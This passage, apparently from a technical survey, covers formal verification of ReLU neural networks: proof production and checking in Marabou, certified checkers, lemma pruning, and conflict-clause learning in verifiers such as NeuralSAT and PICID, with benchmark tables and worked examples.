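Weighted sums of equations can't express every step. In the 2022 version, the only link between v and b was the ReLU itself, so the solver had no linear constraint b ≥ x − 0.5. It can still refute y ≥ 0.6 with neuron a active:

1. Since y ≥ 0.6 and b ≥ 0, x is at least 0.6 and v is at least 0.1.
2. Neuron b has a positive input, so its output equals its input and b ≥ 0.1.
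3. This raises x to at least 0.8 and v to at least 0.3, so b ≥ 0.3.
4. Now x must be at least 1.2, which contradicts x ≤ 1.

The step from v ≥ 0.1 to b ≥ 0.1 depends on the ReLU, and so does the step from v ≥ 0.3 to b ≥ 0.3. Marabou stores each as a lemma, which consists of the new bound, the weights that prove the bound it came from, and the name of the rule that connects them. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules. For a ReLU with input z and output h, Isac and colleagues allowed five:

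- A positive lower bound on h is also a lower bound on z.
- A positive lower bound on z is also a lower bound on h.
- Any upper bound on h is also an upper bound on z.
- If z is at most 0, then h is at most 0.
- A positive upper bound on z is also an upper bound on h.

A lemma applies at the node where the solver found it and at every node below it. Later versions of Marabou need fewer lemmas in cases like this one. They give each ReLU an extra variable for its output minus its input, with a lower bound of 0 (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). For neuron b, this adds b ≥ x − 0.5 to the linear constraints, so the active case needs no lemma. The extra variable also lets the solver split a ReLU by changing bounds instead of adding an equation.

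### Proofs for the aircraft networks

Isac, Barrett and colleagues also wrote a checker, which works through the tree from the root:

1. It confirms that the constraints at the root match the original query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, and updates the bounds.
3. It confirms that each lemma follows from a permitted rule.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations and confirms that the largest possible value is negative.

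Marabou ran on 180 queries, testing four properties on each of the 45 aircraft networks. It answered UNSAT to 113 of them, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, probably because rounding had made the weights inaccurate. A single rejected leaf invalidates a whole proof, so 16 of the 113 proofs failed.

Isac and colleagues gave the subquery at each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic. It confirmed every one as UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right and only the proofs were faulty. The SMT solvers in the Reluplex comparison had failed on most of the full queries, but the subquery at a leaf is much easier because the splits have already fixed many phases. Isac and colleagues suggest using a fast verifier for most of the work and an exact solver for the small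 parts that cause numerical trouble.

Proof production added 5.7% to the running time on average. That figure may understate the overhead, because the team switched off the parts of Marabou that derived bounds without recording proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* warns that disabling such optimizations slows the verifier.

Isac and colleagues report that checking was 66.5% faster than solving on average, but their wording leaves it unclear whether checking took a third of the solving time or two-thirds. On other networks, checking can take longer than solving. In Isac, Refaeli and colleagues' experiments on digit classifiers, the original method took an average of 1,278 seconds to solve a query and 1,633 seconds to check its proof.

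### Who checks the checker

The 2022 checker is a C++ program that uses rounded numbers, so it could accept a faulty proof. It avoids division, which reduces rounding problems but does not eliminate them.

In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra computes with exact numbers of any length, and its users can prove theorems about the same code they run. The first version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, but it finished every aircraft proof the team tried in under 40 minutes. The team had proved some supporting facts of linear algebra but had not yet proved the checker correct.

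In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues completed a soundness proof for their checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. It guarantees that if the checker's algorithm returns UNSAT, the constraints at the root have no solution. The team had to prove only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. The other half, that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution, affects how many answers a verifier can certify but not whether the checker is sound.

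On two benchmarks, the new checker took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as Marabou's verification and original checking together. The earlier factor of 150 compared two checkers, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the improvement. In 2025, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues still listed support for checking lemmas in the Imandra program as future work, so the guarantee apparently does not cover proofs that depend on lemmas.

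Gokavarapu proposes instead that a solver may use fast, rounded arithmetic internally but must export its multipliers as fractions, and that the checker must also compute with fractions. In the active case of the small network, the total is exactly 0 ≤ 1/2 − 3/5 = −1/10, a contradiction. The same kind of certificate can justify a derived bound or a cut if the constraints, scaled by the multipliers, add up to the new inequality instead of a contradiction. Gokavarapu also proves that refuting a system with d variables takes at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many constraints it contains.

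AI agents can now write verified checkers, which take specialists a long time to write by hand. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote all the code and proofs for checkers of UNSAT answers from several kinds of logic solver. A person reviewed the specifications, which define what an accepted certificate must guarantee, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. For most certificate formats, the agents built one checker in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, with a machine-checked soundness proof for each.

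The agents also extended the SMT solver Z3 so that it writes certificates, which for linear arithmetic contain Farkas multipliers as exact fractions. The checkers certified all 3,726 Z3 answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages, including the three that contained the checkers. Philipp also planted defects as a test. The verified checkers stopped all of them, but the tools that supervised the agents failed in six places, which were then repaired.

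None of this work concerned neural networks. A ReLU query consists of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or", so certificates of this kind could in principle cover one. The obstacle is Z3, which solved none of the eight aircraft queries in the 2017 comparison. A more realistic use would be to certify individual leaves, much as cvc5 confirmed the 77 leaves that Marabou's checker had rejected.

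Philipp's results also support verifying checkers. The project found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers, including drat-trim, a checker for SAT solvers. In an early version of the project's own program, swapping two exit commands would make it print "verified" for every proof it rejected, yet the program could still pass formal verification. The agents then extended the soundness proof to cover the step that reports the result.

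### Removing lemmas that a proof does not use

Marabou records lemmas as soon as it finds them, whether or not the proof ends up using them. Proofs for the aircraft networks contained an average of about 302,000 lists of weights, counting those for both lemmas and leaves.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove unnecessary lemmas during the search. When the solver refutes a leaf, their program combines the equations using the leaf's weights and checks the coefficient of each variable. The refutation uses the variable's upper bound if the coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. If that bound came from a lemma, the program marks the lemma as necessary and examines the lemma's proof in the same way. Once the search below a node is complete, the program deletes every unmarked lemma at that node.

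In the small network, for instance, the solver might record b ≤ 0.5 as a lemma because v is at most 0.5. The refutation of y ≥ 0.6 uses only lower bounds on b, so this lemma is unnecessary for the proof.

A second step removes some lemmas that a refutation does use. In one of the paper's examples, the weighted sum is at most −2, but any negative limit would give a contradiction. One of the bounds behind the −2 comes from a lemma. Replacing that bound with the looser one from the original query raises the limit to −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed. The program tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops when removing another would make the limit zero or higher.

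Together, the two steps had the following effects on average, measured on queries that every version of the method solved:

| Networks | Lists of weights, before | After | Checking time, before | After | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| Control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| Digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633.5 s | 266.2 s | +23.9% |
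| Wine types | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | +5.4% |
| Text classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

Most of the reduction came from the first step. On the aircraft networks, that step alone cut the average from 302,021 lists to 59,231. A variant of the second step, which first tries to remove the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, produced proofs of similar size, except on the digit networks, where they were larger.

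Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the results for the 180 aircraft queries were:

| Method | SAT | UNSAT | Timed out | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every lemma | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| First step only | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| Both steps | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |

Without the new method, every failure came from running out of memory. Using both steps produced smaller proofs but solved slightly fewer queries than using the first step alone, perhaps because the second step keeps extra information about each lemma.

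These methods can remove lemmas from a proof, but not leaves, because the proof has to refute every leaf. If a search produces exponentially many leaves, the proof is still exponentially large. A different search might produce a much smaller tree, but unless NP equals coNP, no method can produce a short proof for every safe network.

### Proving a smaller network safe

Merging neurons before the search could reduce the number of leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* describes how to certify the result with two proofs, one that the simplified network has no counterexample and one that it keeps every behavior of the original.

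The simplification comes from CORA, a verifier that merges neurons whose values have similar bounds. It removes these neurons and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything they could contribute. In the small network, b always lies between 0 and 0.5, so an interval from 0 to 1 can replace the term 2b. The simplified output is a − t, where t can be any number in that interval. Its largest value is 1, which refutes the query y ≥ 1.1 without neuron b. The second proof would have to show that b stays between 0 and 0.5.

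Unlike an ordinary network, a network with such intervals gives a range of outputs for each input, so the framework also has to translate it into a query that Marabou accepts. To save time, the method first checks simplified networks without recording proofs. It produces a proof only after it finds a simplified network that is safe.

The paper leaves a full implementation and evaluation for later. According to the paper, proofs should be smaller because merged networks have fewer neurons. But Elboher and colleagues found in 2019 that merging can also slow Marabou down, so the benefit will depend on how much refinement each query needs.

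### Recording only the splits

Marabou's method depends on simplex. Most leading verifiers compute bounds without it, but those bounds also rely on multipliers. In the small network without a split, CROWN's best slope of 0.25 for neuron b corresponds to multipliers of 0.5 for b ≥ x − 0.5 and 1.5 for b ≥ 0, and these multipliers lead to y ≤ 0.75. A certificate for this bound would also have to prove the sloping side of the triangle for neuron a, and Marabou's proof format does not yet support such relaxations.

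*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) avoids the problem by leaving out the multipliers. A verifier records only the combination of phases at each refuted leaf. For the small network, the proof of y < 0.6 would have two entries, "a inactive" and "a active". The checker first confirms that the entries form a complete tree. It then builds a mixed-integer program for each leaf and uses the optimizer Gurobi to confirm that the program has no solution.

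Almost any verifier that splits ReLUs can produce such a proof with little extra work, and Duong and colleagues adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to do so. Their checker has about 800 lines of code, while each of these verifiers has about 20,000.

They tested it on 400 UNSAT queries about 16 image classifiers with up to several thousand neurons. Each verifier and its checker had 1,000 seconds per query to find, write and check a proof:

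| Verifier and checker | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with the new checker | 186 of 200 | 177 of 200 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 70 |

This comparison shows that certified answers are now possible for many networks that Marabou cannot handle. It does not show which checker is better, because a query also counts as unsolved if the verifier fails to finish. The new checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of finished proofs across four configurations of the two verifiers, which is a more direct measure of its performance.

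The cost of the simpler format is that Gurobi may have to repeat part of the search. A leaf fixes only some of the phases, and wherever others are still unstable, Gurobi may have to split them. In the extreme case, a tree with no splits would be a valid proof, and the checker would have to solve the entire query itself. The two verifiers differed in how much work they left for this stage:

| Verifier | Leaves per proof, mean | Median | Unstable ReLUs per leaf, mean | Median |
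|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT's trees were smaller, but their leaves were harder to solve. Duong and colleagues suggest that a verifier could split further than it needs to, which would give the checker more leaves to solve in parallel, each of them easier.

Anyone who relies on this checker has to trust Gurobi, a large commercial program that uses rounded arithmetic. Duong and colleagues point out, however, that a second optimizer could confirm Gurobi's answers. Marabou's proofs take more memory, but a checker can confirm them using only multiplication and addition. A combined system could organize the proof with the small split tree and use an exact solver to compute the multipliers at each leaf.

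### What a valid proof leaves out

If the checker is correct, a verifier's mistake in choosing splits, bounds or weights can make the checker reject a proof but cannot make it accept a false one. Proof checking would therefore catch the false UNSAT answers that can go undetected in the competition when no tool finds a counterexample. However, the guarantee does not cover the steps that produce the constraints the checker reads.

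In the 2022 experiments, Marabou simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so an error in the simplification could produce a valid proof of a different query. Philipp found a related fault in an SMT solver, which produced valid proofs that refuted a problem other than the one it had received. A checker can guard against this by building its own constraints from the original network and property. Duong and colleagues' checker does this, although its translation of the network and property into constraints could still contain an error.

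The proofs also don't account for rounding when the network runs, even if the checker uses exact arithmetic. An exact checker would accept the proof of "y ≥ 0.1" for the earlier network whose output rounds to 0. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note that modeling any particular implementation of a network remains an open problem.

A checker also cannot determine whether the engineer wrote the intended property. For the contradictory input region from the first section, x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, adding −x ≤ −1 to x ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −2, which is a valid certificate. The multipliers provide a clue in this case, because every constraint that describes the network has a multiplier of zero. A proof that never uses the network shows that the input region or the output condition contradicts itself.

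## Learning from refuted cases, 2018 to 2026

A proof has to refute every leaf of its search tree, but one refutation can sometimes cover several leaves. If a verifier has fixed ten phases and the contradiction depends on only three of them, the same contradiction rules out every other case with those three phases. The verifier can record this as a conflict clause, which excludes that combination of phases from any solution.

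### Clause learning in SAT solvers

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced conflict-driven clause learning in 1996 with GRASP, a solver for propositional formulas. It improved on DPLL, a search procedure developed from Davis and Putnam's method in the early 1960s. DPLL guesses a value for a variable, works out what follows, and reverses its latest guess when it reaches a contradiction. It derives most consequences from the rule that if all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true.

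Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, explain clause learning with an example that amounts to these four clauses:

- not p or q
- not p or r or t
- not q or s
- not r or not s

Suppose the solver's third guess made t false, its fourth and fifth guesses set other variables, and its sixth makes p true. The first clause then forces q to be true, and the third forces s. The second clause forces r, because p is true and t is false. But the last clause does not allow r and s to both be true.

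To find the cause, the solver starts from the violated clause and works backward with the resolution rule:

1. The violated clause is "not r or not s".
2. Resolving it with the clause that forced r gives "not s or not p or t".
3. Resolving that with the clause that forced s gives "not q or not p or t".
4. Resolving that with the clause that forced q gives "not p or t".

The solver stops there because p is the only variable in the clause whose value dates from the sixth guess. It records "not p or t" and jumps back to the third guess. Since t is false there, p must be false too. DPLL would also have made p false, but after changing its fourth or fifth guess it could have set p to true again and reached the same contradiction.

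Solvers also restart from time to time, dropping all their guesses but keeping the learned clauses. A learned clause follows from the original formula, so adding it never changes the answer. Because it follows by resolution, Haken's bound for the pigeonhole formulas also applies to these solvers.

### Networks made of yes-or-no values

A binarized network is the easiest kind to encode for a SAT solver. Almost all its weights are 1 or −1, and each hidden neuron outputs 1 or −1 depending on whether a sum reaches a threshold. In 2018, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues translated such networks exactly into propositional formulas in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*.

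Take a neuron that outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 0.3, where each input is 1 or −1. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the threshold of 0.3 has the same effect as a threshold of 1. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these statements are true: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = −1. Three clauses can express this condition, one for each pair of statements, and each clause requires at least one statement in its pair to be true. For neurons with hundreds of inputs, Narodytska and colleagues avoided listing combinations by adding helper variables that represent counts, such as "at least 5 of the first 20 statements are true".

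They also tried a guided search that divides the formula in two. The first part contains the permitted changes to the image and the first block of neurons, and the second contains the rest of the network. The solver finds a changed image and the resulting outputs of the first block, then checks whether the second part can turn those outputs into a wrong label. If it can't, the solver extracts a subset of the outputs that already makes a wrong label impossible and, as with a conflict clause, uses it to exclude every case that shares this subset.

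They tested networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on 200 images from each of three sets of handwritten digits, allowing 300 seconds per query. The formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. The table gives the number of queries each method settled, with the permitted change to each pixel in gray levels:

| Images | Permitted change | Integer programming | SAT solver | Guided search |
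|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| Plain digits | 3 | 148 | 187 | 181 |
| Plain digits | 5 | 165 | 191 | 188 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| Rotated digits | 3 | 155 | 193 | 198 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 170 | 196 | 198 |
| Digits on a photograph | 1 | 143 | 191 | 191 |
| Digits on a photograph | 3 | 67 | 107 | 119 |
| Digits on a photograph | 5 | 70 | 104 | 116 |

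For the digits on photographs, the guided search gave 191 answers at a change of 1, of which 138 were proofs of robustness. At a change of 5, it gave 116 answers, of which 4 were proofs and 112 were counterexamples. Both SAT methods beat integer programming throughout, but the experiment compares whole solvers, so it does not show how much learned clauses contributed.

### Dividing the work for ReLU networks

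The values in a ReLU network are real numbers, so a formula over true-or-false variables can describe only the phases, with one variable per ReLU. As in other SMT solvers, a SAT engine chooses the phases and an arithmetic solver checks the linear constraints. For clause learning, the arithmetic solver must also report which phases caused a contradiction, so the SAT engine can record a clause and decide how far to jump back. If a contradiction depends on none of the engine's choices, the query is UNSAT. This design is called DPLL(T), or CDCL(T) with clause learning, where T is the theory the arithmetic solver handles.

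A SAT engine given a propositional formula starts with thousands of clauses, but for a ReLU network it starts only with clauses stating that each neuron is active or inactive. All other useful information has to come from the arithmetic solver, so the value of clause learning depends on how well that solver identifies the cause of each contradiction.

### Four leaves, three or two

The small network from the first section shows how much the explanation matters. The query is y ≥ 0.6, with y = a − 2b and x from −1 to 1. Suppose the verifier splits neuron b first and keeps the original triangle for neuron a after the split. Both halves then still allow the spurious candidate with y = 0.75, so the verifier has to split a in each, and a search without learning visits four leaves:

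| Leaf | Neuron b | Neuron a | Why there is no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inactive | active | y = x, and x is at most 0.5 |
| 2 | inactive | inactive | y = 0 |
| 3 | active | active | y = 1 − x, and x is at least 0.5 |
| 4 | active | inactive | x would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0 |

The refutation of leaf 1 in the table uses x ≤ 0.5, which holds only because b is inactive, so the verifier learns the clause "a is inactive or b is active". At leaf 2, a = 0 and b ≥ 0 are enough to limit y to 0. Since b ≥ 0 holds whether or not b is active, the verifier learns "a is active". Together the two clauses force both neurons to be active, so only leaf 3 remains, and three leaves are enough.

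Leaf 1 has a better explanation. The earlier proof tree for this query showed that y is at most 0.5 when a is active. The only facts it used about b were b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5, which hold in both of b's phases. The refutation therefore depends only on a, and the verifier learns "a is inactive". It drops its choice for b, makes a inactive, and finds that y is at most 0. The query is UNSAT after two leaves, and the verifier never searches the half in which b is active.

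Both refutations of leaf 1 limit y to 0.5, so a solver that looks for any contradiction could return either. They lead to different clauses, and the shorter one excludes more phase combinations. A clause with k phases excludes one in 2ᵏ of all combinations, which is half for one phase but about one in a million for 20.

A clause that includes every phase chosen on the way to a leaf excludes nothing new in an ordinary tree search, because the search never returns to that combination. If the explanations for leaves 1 and 2 had both included b, the verifier would have had to check all four leaves. Such clauses can help only if the search restarts in a different order or if they are reused in another query.

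Better bounds can have the same effect as better clauses. Recomputing the triangle for a after splitting on b also reduces the search to two leaves.

### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer built NeuralSAT to combine clause learning with the fast bounds of verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. After each choice of a neuron's phase, its arithmetic solver runs a linear program, tightens the input ranges and computes bounds for every neuron. If the bounds fix another neuron's phase, NeuralSAT passes that phase to the SAT solver. Checking every neuron this way added only about 4% to the running time on average.

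A test of restarts in NeuralSAT used 60 robustness queries about image classifiers, all of them UNSAT. The set excluded queries that two other verifiers could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT restarted up to three times, whenever it had explored 300 branches or run for 50 seconds. With a limit of 30 minutes per query, it solved 58 queries with restarts and 38 without. The median number of choices fell by 9% with restarts.

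Both versions in the experiment learned clauses, so it does not isolate the effect of clause learning. Duong and colleagues argue that a restart without learned clauses would only shuffle the search order, but they did not test this. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 queries without clause learning.

In the largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, each learned clause contained the phases of 16 neurons on average. Duong and colleagues calculate that one such clause could exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. That number is large because the network has so many neurons, but it is only one in 65,536 of all combinations.

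Duong and colleagues also compared NeuralSAT with Marabou, which follows the same general design but did not learn clauses at the time. Marabou did better on small networks but could not handle the larger ones. They attribute NeuralSAT's advantage on the larger networks to clause learning, but NeuralSAT also computes its bounds by a different method and on a graphics processor.

A later version, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, described in 2025, explores both phases of a neuron in parallel and shares learned clauses between the branches. They ran it on the benchmarks of the 2024 competition with a limit of 500 seconds per query:

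| Verifier | UNSAT answers | SAT answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned for each benchmark | 1,298 | 982 |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 | 1,296 | 981 |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 | 1,201 | 973 |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 |

NeuralSAT nearly matched α,β-CROWN without tuning, using the same settings throughout. Its progress since 2024 came from changes other than clause learning. Of the 95 additional proofs, 61 came from two image benchmarks, where the new version uses less memory to handle large numbers of outputs. Another 33 came from text classifiers, which it now first tries to solve as mixed-integer programs.

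### Clauses from proofs

The Farkas weights that certify a leaf also show which phases the refutation depends on. The verifier PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to derive conflict clauses. It combines Marabou, as the arithmetic solver, with the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

When Marabou refutes a case, PICID traces the refutation back through its lemmas, as in the method for removing unnecessary lemmas from proofs. Whenever the refutation relies on a bound from a chosen phase, PICID adds the opposite phase to the clause. Dropping unnecessary lemmas may shorten the clause further. For leaf 1 of the small network, the weights that use x ≤ 0.5 would give the two-phase clause, and the weights that use b ≥ x − 0.5 would give the one-phase clause.

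In 2017, Planet searched for short conflict clauses, but it had to solve extra linear programs to find them. Isac and colleagues describe clause learning in most other verifiers as either naive or dependent on solving the case again. PICID derives each clause from an existing proof, so every clause comes with its own proof.

They compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The limit was 90 minutes per query for the aircraft and digit networks and 30 minutes for the others. The times are averages over UNSAT queries that every version solved:

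| Networks | UNSAT answers, Marabou | PICID | PICID on 16 cores | Seconds, Marabou | Seconds, PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 82 | 95 | 110 | 522 | 226 |
| Control systems | 7 | 8 | 10 | 174 | 64 |
| Text classifiers | 202 | 246 | 263 | 94 | 19 |
| Digits | 165 | 209 | 215 | 343 | 75 |

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as this version of Marabou, partly because writing proofs in the new format slows Marabou down. It was 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as Marabou using its own proof format. PICID also chooses its splits differently, so the figures do not measure the effect of the clauses alone.

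The results were mixed for SAT queries, those where a counterexample exists. On the text classifiers, PICID found 620 counterexamples and Marabou found 578, but on the digit networks PICID found 25 and Marabou found 36. A conflict clause removes regions that contain no counterexample. A proof that no counterexample exists has to cover those regions, but a search that finds a counterexample early may never enter them.

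The proofs use Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and Carcara, an independent checker, checks them with exact arithmetic. If Marabou can't justify a step, PICID marks it as a hole. In one control-system query PICID wrongly answered UNSAT, but the holes in its proof showed which cases could contain the error. Carcara also rejected the proofs for two other queries.

### Reusing conflicts in later queries

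Many tasks require a series of similar queries about one network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) showed that a conflict clause stays valid if the next query only narrows the input region or the set of unwanted outputs. Any solution to the narrower query would also solve the original one, so a combination of phases that had no solution in the original query still has none.

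For the small network and the query y ≥ 0.6, the clause "a is inactive" is valid. It remains valid for y ≥ 0.7, or if x ranges only from −1 to 0.8. It is not valid for y ≥ 0.4, because x = 0.5 satisfies that query with a active.

The method records all the phases chosen on the way to each refuted leaf as a clause, without shortening the list. These clauses are useless in the search that produced them, but they can help in a later query, which may choose its phases in a different order. A SAT solver checks the clauses at every step of that query and can use them to rule out a subquery or fix further phases.

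They added the method to Marabou and tried it on three tasks. The first used binary search to find how far each of 1,000 digit images could change before the label might change. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185. Clauses carry over only from a larger radius to a smaller one. After a proof, the search tries only larger radii, so it cannot reuse the conflicts from that proof.

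The second task concerned a network that certifies the safety of a spacecraft docking maneuver. If a query timed out, the verifier halved the input region and passed its conflicts on to both halves. For the 491 queries that needed a split, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup. The average excludes 189 queries that did not need one.

The gains came from a small number of clauses. On average, the verifier recorded about eight conflicts in the docking task and used them fewer than two times to rule out a subquery or fix a phase. Either step can save a large part of the search if it happens early.

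The third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Conflicts arose where they could be reused for only 70 of 1,000 images. For those images, reusing them reduced the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. In the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, because recording conflicts takes time.

### Looking for facts before the search needs them

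The methods described so far learn only from cases the search has refuted. Davis and Wu also collect facts, called lookahead lemmas, before the search starts. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU in each phase in turn and computes quick bounds. If the bounds contradict the query, the ReLU must have the other phase. If the bounds fix the phase of a second ReLU, the method records that the first phase implies the second.

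In the small network, b is active only when x ≥ 0.5, and a is then active too. The method can therefore exclude the combination of b active and a inactive, whatever the query. For the query y ≥ 0.6, if the method's quick bounds are as tight as the triangles, they refute both phases of a, which proves the query UNSAT before the search begins.

These implications also shorten learned clauses. If a clause excludes a combination of five phases and one of them follows from another, the method can drop the one that follows. It then adds the remaining phases one at a time, starting with the one that tightened the bounds most, and recomputes the bounds. If three phases produce a contradiction, a clause excluding just those three replaces the original. When the search establishes new phases for the whole query, the method probes the other ReLUs again.

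Davis and Wu added this to Marabou with PICID's clauses, and to α,β-CROWN with BICCOS cuts:

| Verifier | Benchmark | UNSAT before | UNSAT after | SAT before | SAT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Aircraft | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| Marabou | Digits | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| Marabou | Text classifiers | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
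| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 70 | 70 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 43 | 43 |

The number of proofs rose by 10% to 34% on Marabou, but by only one to four per benchmark on α,β-CROWN. Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples on the text classifiers. Davis and Wu explain that the new facts change the order of the search, which can by chance delay the part that contains a counterexample. Probing took 19% of Marabou's total time on the digit networks and at most 6% on every other benchmark.

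### A design without measurements

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verifier that learns only facts with a certificate in exact fractions. Like PICID, it derives conflict clauses from Farkas multipliers. It also learns bounds by merging branches. If one certificate proves y ≤ 0 on half of a region and another proves y ≤ 1 on the other half, then y ≤ 1 holds on the whole region, and the verifier can add this as a linear constraint.

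The design also uses spurious candidates to choose which ReLUs to treat exactly. The verifier runs the real network on the candidate's input, finds which of the candidate's ReLU values are wrong, and replaces the relaxation of at least one of those ReLUs with its exact constraint. In the small network, the spurious candidate x = 0.5, a = 0.75, b = 0 has the wrong value only for a, so the verifier makes a exact. That alone proves the property and avoids the unhelpful first split on b. Each round makes at least one more ReLU exact, so there can be no more rounds than unstable ReLUs.

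Gokavarapu released no software and ran no experiments, so nobody knows whether the design would save time. In the paper's example with two ReLUs, merging the branches gives y ≤ 1. The relaxation had already given this bound before the split, so the example shows that the rule is valid but not that it helps.

### Long explanations and fast bounds

In a propositional formula, a single, often short, clause forces each derived value. In a network, however, a bound on a neuron depends on every neuron that feeds into it, and through them on many earlier phases, each of which may tighten the bound only slightly. Leaving a phase out of the explanation loosens the bound, and the contradiction still holds only if enough margin remains. Therefore, queries that hold by a narrow margin, which are already the hardest to prove, also tend to produce the longest clauses.

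Recomputing bounds after a split adds dependencies that are easy to miss. In the small network, making b inactive tightens the sloping side of the triangle for a from (x + 1)/2 to (x + 1)/3. Any refutation that uses the tighter line depends on the phase of b, even if no constraint on b appears in it. A verifier that doesn't track this dependency could learn a false clause and then answer UNSAT when a solution exists. Including every chosen phase in the clause is safe but makes it nearly useless.

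The bookkeeping also competes with a faster way to refute cases, which is to compute bounds for many subqueries at once on a graphics processor. Conflict analysis follows one chain of reasons at a time, and a clause learned from one subquery comes too late to help with the others in the same batch.

On CIFAR CNN-B-Adv, Davis and Wu's method reduced the average number of subqueries α,β-CROWN needed by 71%, from about 9,100 to 2,650. The average time for a proof fell by only about 10%, from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

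PICID does not use the fast bounds, because a proof of them would be much harder to write. On the 180 aircraft queries, NeuralSAT gave 135 UNSAT answers, and PICID gave 95 without parallel search. But NeuralSAT's checker confirmed only 58 of its 135 answers, because the others had no proof or exceeded the checker's limits. The Carcara checker fully confirmed 94 of PICID's 95.
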